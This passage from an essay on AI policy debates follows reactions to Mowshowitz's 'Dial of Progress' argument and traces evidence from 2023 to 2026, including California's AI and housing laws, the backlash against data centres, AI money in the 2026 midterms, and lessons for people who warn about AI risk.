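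One reader thought Cowen was coaching the people worried about AI. In this reader's view, Cowen wanted to keep the subject in the news without being written off as a doomer, and his criticism was advice to find talking points that sounded more realistic and carried more status. Mowshowitz could imagine Cowen trying this but didn't think it could work, because people need to hear such advice directly. Some of the advice also made no sense to him, such as recruiting car dealers in Republican states or building models as detailed as those of climate science. The reader conceded that Mowshowitz's theory was probably better. A LessWrong reader had also interpreted Cowen exactly as Mowshowitz did for weeks before the post appeared, though presumably from much the same public evidence.

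Someone who argues badly in public for effect should argue better in private, whereas someone who has fooled himself should say the same thing in both settings. Mowshowitz found Cowen more direct in person, and Cowen had himself stated the idea of blunt public messages in 2020, so there is some evidence that he was being strategic. Andreessen's readers offered no comparable evidence about him, and his investments explain his conduct with fewer assumptions.

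The evidence is thin even for Cowen. One reader speculated, without evidence, that Cowen had already confirmed the theory privately and that Mowshowitz couldn't say so. Another noted that Cowen reads all his email and nearly always replies, so people could have asked him. The reader who wrote about bad feelings spreading had never succeeded in getting people with one-dial views on other subjects to admit it in private.

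### Yglesias's case for judging technologies one by one

Yglesias had been drafting an article about the "techno-optimist's fallacy" for much of 2023, but kept abandoning it because he suspected that nobody really committed the fallacy. Then Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Technological progress has done people enormous good overall, and the fallacy is to infer from this that every particular advance is good.

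He writes, "You can't answer specific questions at such a high level of generality," and he deliberately chooses easy counterexamples. Drug makers and dealers have become far more productive at supplying fentanyl, and he expects even optimists who live in San Francisco to call this bad. People were right to learn how to dry herbs and make matches, but inventing cigarettes did a lot of harm. Even nuclear power, which he thinks governments regulated far too heavily, needs somebody to store the waste safely.

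Yglesias mainly objects to the way Andreessen argues about AI. He thinks Andreessen avoids the details and tries to turn a general liking for technology into support for building superintelligence quickly. Someone who believed in the single dial would argue this way, and one of Yglesias's readers pointed out the connection to Mowshowitz. Yglesias doesn't claim to know whether the AI labs can build superintelligence. He compares the prospect to hearing that advanced aliens will land tomorrow, which would be both exciting and frightening, and notes that ocean-going ships were bad for the indigenous peoples of the Americas.

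Several of Mowshowitz's readers thought he had oversimplified the optimists' position. They suggested that most optimists accept that some inventions do harm, but doubt that governments can identify those inventions in advance or stop them, and would rather regulate how people use them. One gave the example of the internet, where early regulators would have worried about pornography and lost jobs but encouraged the wider political participation that this reader thinks did the real damage.

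This is a better position than the manifesto's, and it is a serious argument against detailed early rules for AI. But it relies on an average over past technologies, and people survived all of those and could correct their mistakes. That average is much weaker evidence about a technology that might leave nobody to correct the mistakes.

Yglesias returned to the subject in April 2026 in *Technological progress isn't always good*. He accepts that the Luddites, skilled workers who smashed machines, were wrong about the technology of their time, but denies that opponents of new technology are always wrong.

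His examples show that the law already makes many distinctions between technologies. Shops can't sell tactical nuclear weapons, for instance, and hardly anyone considers that an attack on progress. But none of this proves that a public campaign about AI can stay narrow.

### Why a mass movement would make the trades harder

One LessWrong reader raised a practical problem with Mowshowitz's bargain. Newcomers keep asking why nobody is leading a mass movement to shut down AI. The usual answer is that such movements are hard to direct, that AI may need very specific solutions, and that political polarisation would make sensible discussion harder. These are good reasons for people worried about extinction to stay out of such a movement, and they fit Mowshowitz's suggestion of working outside the mainstream.

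But AI frightens people in many ways, so a movement may appear whether the experts want it or not. If the experts have promised to keep out of it, they can't steer it, and it may become stupider. Supporters of progress would also find it hard to check who was keeping the promise. They would see crowds demanding a shutdown, and could easily conclude that the other side had broken it.

The reader was more hopeful about the part of the bargain that covered other fields. Funders concerned with extinction could give grants for other kinds of technical progress and lobby against regulations that everybody agrees are bad. Outsiders can see a grant, and a funder can make one without controlling anyone else.

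### The post's record in the 2023 Review

Each December, LessWrong members review posts from the year before, so "The Dial of Progress" became eligible at the end of 2024. Under the rules in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, a post needed two positive votes to enter the discussion phase, and then at least one written review to reach the final vote.

"The Dial of Progress" is not in the published ranking, which runs from place 0 to place 213, and it has no published review, so the discussion it received is the comments from 2023. One of them asked, with prediction markets in mind, whether the post would make the top fifty.

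The post's absence from the final ranking is weak evidence about its quality. One user counted 392 nominated posts during the review, but the final ranking lists only 214, and lacking a review was enough to eliminate a post. Four other posts by Mowshowitz made the list, the highest being a book review in 48th place. The CAIS statement ranked 4th. One of its signatories wrote in a review that it had made extinction risk a respectable subject, and that he almost always showed its text when speaking to officials and business leaders.

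## Evidence since 2023 and its lessons for warning about AI

Since 2023, people who became more afraid of AI have not clearly turned against nuclear reactors and new housing too, and legislatures that restricted AI have not clearly found it harder to deregulate anything else. Both should have happened if public debate had only one dial. The fight over data centres comes close to fitting that pattern.

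### Whether attitudes move together

Pew Research Center polls allow a rough comparison between attitudes to AI and to nuclear power, the technology that public fear most famously held back. The share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while the share who favoured building more nuclear power plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. But these were separate polls, and both shares could rise even if the people who distrust AI are also the most likely to distrust reactors. A better test would be to ask the same people about both technologies before and after they heard a warning about AI.

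Experiments can at least show how a warning affects the people who hear it. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with 10,800 participants from the US and Britain, according to the Zurich research initiative DIZH. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still worried them more.

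Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems AI already causes. The result is good evidence against it, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The study is much weaker evidence about the dial. If extinction warnings were a distraction, worry about present harms should fall, whereas on the one-dial theory it should rise along with worry about everything else. The study found no fall, which rules out only the distraction. It also covered only AI, so it would have missed any change the headlines caused in people's views of gene editing or power plants. Mowshowitz discussed the study in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, whose title gives his view that people who worry about one danger of AI tend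 to worry about the others. That would be compatible with a single dial for AI, even if technology as a whole has many.

### California's two laws

In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. That year it also exempted most new housing in cities from a slow environmental review and passed SB 79, which allows taller apartment buildings near major transit stops. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 53 and SB 79.

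This is close to the combination that the strict theory rules out. Wiener asked for a narrow restriction on AI and more freedom to build homes, and the legislature passed both within weeks of each other. Voters didn't punish him. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups fighting over AI policy, lists him among the Democrats who won seats in Congress in November 2026 with help from pro-safety money.

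Wiener's campaigns were public. His earlier and stricter AI bill, SB 1047, caused a loud national argument before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and Californians had been arguing about housing for much longer. That makes it harder for a believer in the dial to answer that legislators and lobbyists worked out the details, and that the theory always allowed for nuance among insiders.

The better reply is that SB 53 is mild. It mostly requires companies to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. So California is evidence that a narrow exception can pass without slowing other fields, but not that an exception strong enough to prevent extinction could. San Francisco is also unusually friendly to politicians who know a lot about AI.

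### Data centres and spillover into energy

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and often water. In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused permits for new data centres until regulators could study the effects on the grid, water and local communities (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*). Abbott had spent years inviting the industry to his state. In November he lost to Gina Hinojosa, who wanted an immediate moratorium, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

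On the same day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, Gage reports. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that residents of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter.

Anger at data centres becomes spillover only when it reaches projects that have little to do with AI, because data centres are themselves part of AI. There are some signs of that. Heatmap's *People Who Hate Renewables Hate Data Centers, Too* (2026) covers local fights in which opposition to renewables and opposition to data centres overlap, and Gearino (2026), in *Where Opposition to Data Centers and Renewable Energy Projects Converge*, asks why rural America resists large infrastructure projects in general.

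In Michigan, anger at data centres was catching up with an older anger at renewables, as the title of Heatmap's *Data Center Outrage Catches Up to Renewables Outrage in Michigan* (2026) indicates. This suggests that people who already disliked big projects nearby came to dislike data centres too, rather than that fear of AI turned them against wind farms. New York has seen a surge of local laws against solar power, and a renewables group alleges that a single activist may be behind it, according to Heatmap's *Why New York State Suddenly Has So Many Solar Restrictions* (2026). Anyone who only counted new restrictions could easily mistake that surge for a change in the national mood.

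The best candidate for real spillover is in the US Senate. Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026) describes a compromise bill that arrived when campaigners against pipelines and for protecting federal land were already mobilised. The progress movement champions permitting reform because it would speed up approval of power plants and transmission lines. If anger at data centres defeated the bill, reactors and geothermal plants would have to wait too, and Cowen and Andreessen could fairly call that the kind of damage a single dial would cause.

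But warnings about extinction probably did little to produce this anger. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and the safety of children who use chatbots. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. If so, people who warned about extinction can't take much credit for the backlash and could not have prevented it by keeping quiet.

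### What the midterms settled

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by large margins in November 2026, and commentators disagree about how much AI contributed. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger at data centres helped. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

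Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim's more cautious view still seems safer, because a lifelong Democrat can call AI a major factor and vote as they would have anyway. Newsroom America's summary of an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton also mentions high prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran.

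The campaign does suggest that politicians group technology issues together. Semafor cited an analysis that found anti-tech or anti-data-centre advertisements from Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to question AI companies about testing models before release, but also about bias in the models' answers and the companies' donations to the White House ballroom. So there may be something like a dial for "big tech", though much narrower than Mowshowitz's. A careful proposal about dangerous models could still get caught up in a fight about billionaires as a result.

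Hashim nevertheless predicts that Congress will pass a well-aimed law in the first months of 2027, with tough safety standards and mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. When he wrote, the Democrats looked likely to have 56 Senate seats, so they would need only four Republicans. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and Hashim admits that nothing about that is certain.

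Newton is less confident. He points out that a company can move a data centre to another state or country, so regulating AI is harder than banning buildings. He also recalls that Congress passed no meaningful regulation of social media despite years of anger after 2016, leaving most of the response to judges and juries.

### Whether anyone took up the bargain

Mowshowitz had offered supporters of progress a set of trades, including honest discussion and joint campaigning in other fields. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 instead describes a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology, under names that include existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and de-growth. This is the nearest he has come to stating the one-dial theory. He treats worries about AI and worries about carbon emissions as part of the same movement, which he did not do in his June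 essay.

Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) criticizes the manifesto from a pro-technology position. It agrees that innovation has lifted many people out of poverty, but objects that the manifesto treats anyone who looks into technology's problems as an enemy of progress. It argues that ignoring these problems would limit growth.

Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz then each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums), according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The network started in August 2025 with around $100 million, and it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First,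 a rival network backed by the AI company Anthropic, spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future did badly after that. It backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more defeats in competitive races, while Hashim considers South Carolina the only competitive race the network entered. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

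This spending fits the one-dial theory, but it fits just as well with the simpler explanation that Andreessen is defending his investments. His firm has also been a major donor to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main network, which spent $154.5 million this cycle, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

Cowen's arguments changed after 2023. In April 2025 he wrote on Marginal Revolution that OpenAI's o3 model already counted as AGI, but that this was not in itself a social event because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. Evidence could refute this claim about how fast AI changes the world, whereas his "radical agnosticism" of 2023 was much harder to test. He also remained willing to discuss catastrophes. A long interview with Patel included ten minutes on cheap weapons of mass destruction and a separate segment on AI. Mowshowitz called the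 interview excellent and responded at length, so the two sides had some of the open discussion he had asked for, but they reached no agreement.

Cowen's 2023 prediction about national security has also proved fairly accurate. WilmerHale's list of what Congress will ask federal agencies about AI mostly covers chip exports to China, military planning and cyberattacks. The government has twice renamed its AI Safety Institute, whose name now includes "Super Intelligence" but not "Safety". But competition with China would probably have brought in the security agencies even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

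Jason Crawford kept to the middle position. He continued to promote progress in general, and The Roots of Progress describes him revising a chapter called "The Progress Agenda" for a forthcoming book and adding a paragraph on immigration. He uses AI heavily for research but doesn't think it writes well enough to draft his essays. The middle has had less money than either side. Gage's guide describes a faction of "Pragmatists", who shape the text of bills and had no super PAC money supporting them.

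Mowshowitz has kept up his half of the joint campaigning. Balsa Research, the non-profit he founded in 2022, works on causes such as repealing the Jones Act, a law that makes shipping between American ports expensive. On AI, he has moved away from the trade in which worried people would stop asking for a slowdown. In *Pick Your Poison*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argued that modest prudence may not be enough and discussed the need to pace the most advanced development. He also said that AI editing had finally become good enough to use. He still praises the everyday benefits of AI while asking for caution about the most powerful systems, a combination that a single dial would make useless.

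### Lessons for people who warn about AI

The California case gives people who want a narrow restriction some reason to say exactly what it covers. For example, they could ask for tests of the few most powerful models before release and say they don't object to AI tutors or new power lines. A legislator can turn a request that specific into a bill, and opponents will find it harder to call it an attack on technology.

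The argument against careful distinctions is that they don't seem to excite anyone. Trippenbach and colleagues found that public concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. The data-centre campaigns were blunt, and they won almost everywhere. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned US data-centre expansion. Someone who mainly wants delay could reasonably prefer such moratoria to a law like SB 53.

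This is a strong argument, but a moratorium stops construction where voters are angriest, and the company can build elsewhere. Anger also doesn't determine what a law will contain. If Hashim is right, voters who were upset about electricity bills will have helped pass a law on testing dangerous models, because somebody had already worked out its contents. If Newton is right, those voters may get nothing. Either way, it helps to have a precise proposal ready before the public gets angry, and to avoid promising voters that it will lower their bills.

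Claims to support growth in other fields are more convincing when outsiders can check them. Wiener can point to a housing law and Mowshowitz to an organisation, which is stronger evidence than saying that they love technology. People who worry about AI could provide similar evidence by publicly supporting the Senate's permitting bill while other critics of data centres oppose it.

But they may have a good reason not to. Faster approval of power plants would also mean more electricity for data centres, and so faster AI progress. Mowshowitz accepted that kind of drawback when he said he would turn up the whole dial, but someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years might not. Supporting housing and medical research avoids most of this conflict. There is also little sign that such support makes opponents less hostile. Andreessen's firm fought SB 1047 even though Wiener was already one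 of the country's best-known advocates of building more homes.

Asking what an opponent fears before refuting their argument can also help. If Cowen now thinks AI will spread slowly, arguments about whether a superintelligent system would have goals won't persuade him, but evidence of faster adoption might. An opponent who fears spillover from AI regulation might care more about whether a rule expires after five years or applies only above a certain amount of computing power. Asking can waste time when someone is defending an investment, and people don't always know or admit their reasons. In a public debate, the audience matters more than the opponent and may need to hear the bad argument answered anyway.

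The choice between private persuasion and public campaigning has become harder since Mowshowitz proposed doing more in private. Private work is still the natural way to settle technical details, and it doesn't turn AI safety into a party issue. Teirstein and Yoder (2026) report in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* that experts doubt AI infrastructure can stay out of partisan politics for long. The election increased that danger because Public First supported candidates of both parties, but its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. A bill that looks like a Democratic project would be easier for Trump to veto.

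But private work depends on officials and companies being willing to listen, and public pressure can make them more or less willing. Hashim expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation because they don't want to upset the new Congress. Private arrangements are also becoming harder to keep secret. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas, and advises companies to review past dealings with government and make sure any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress. If someone reassures the public while warning officials in private, the warnings are likely to come out.
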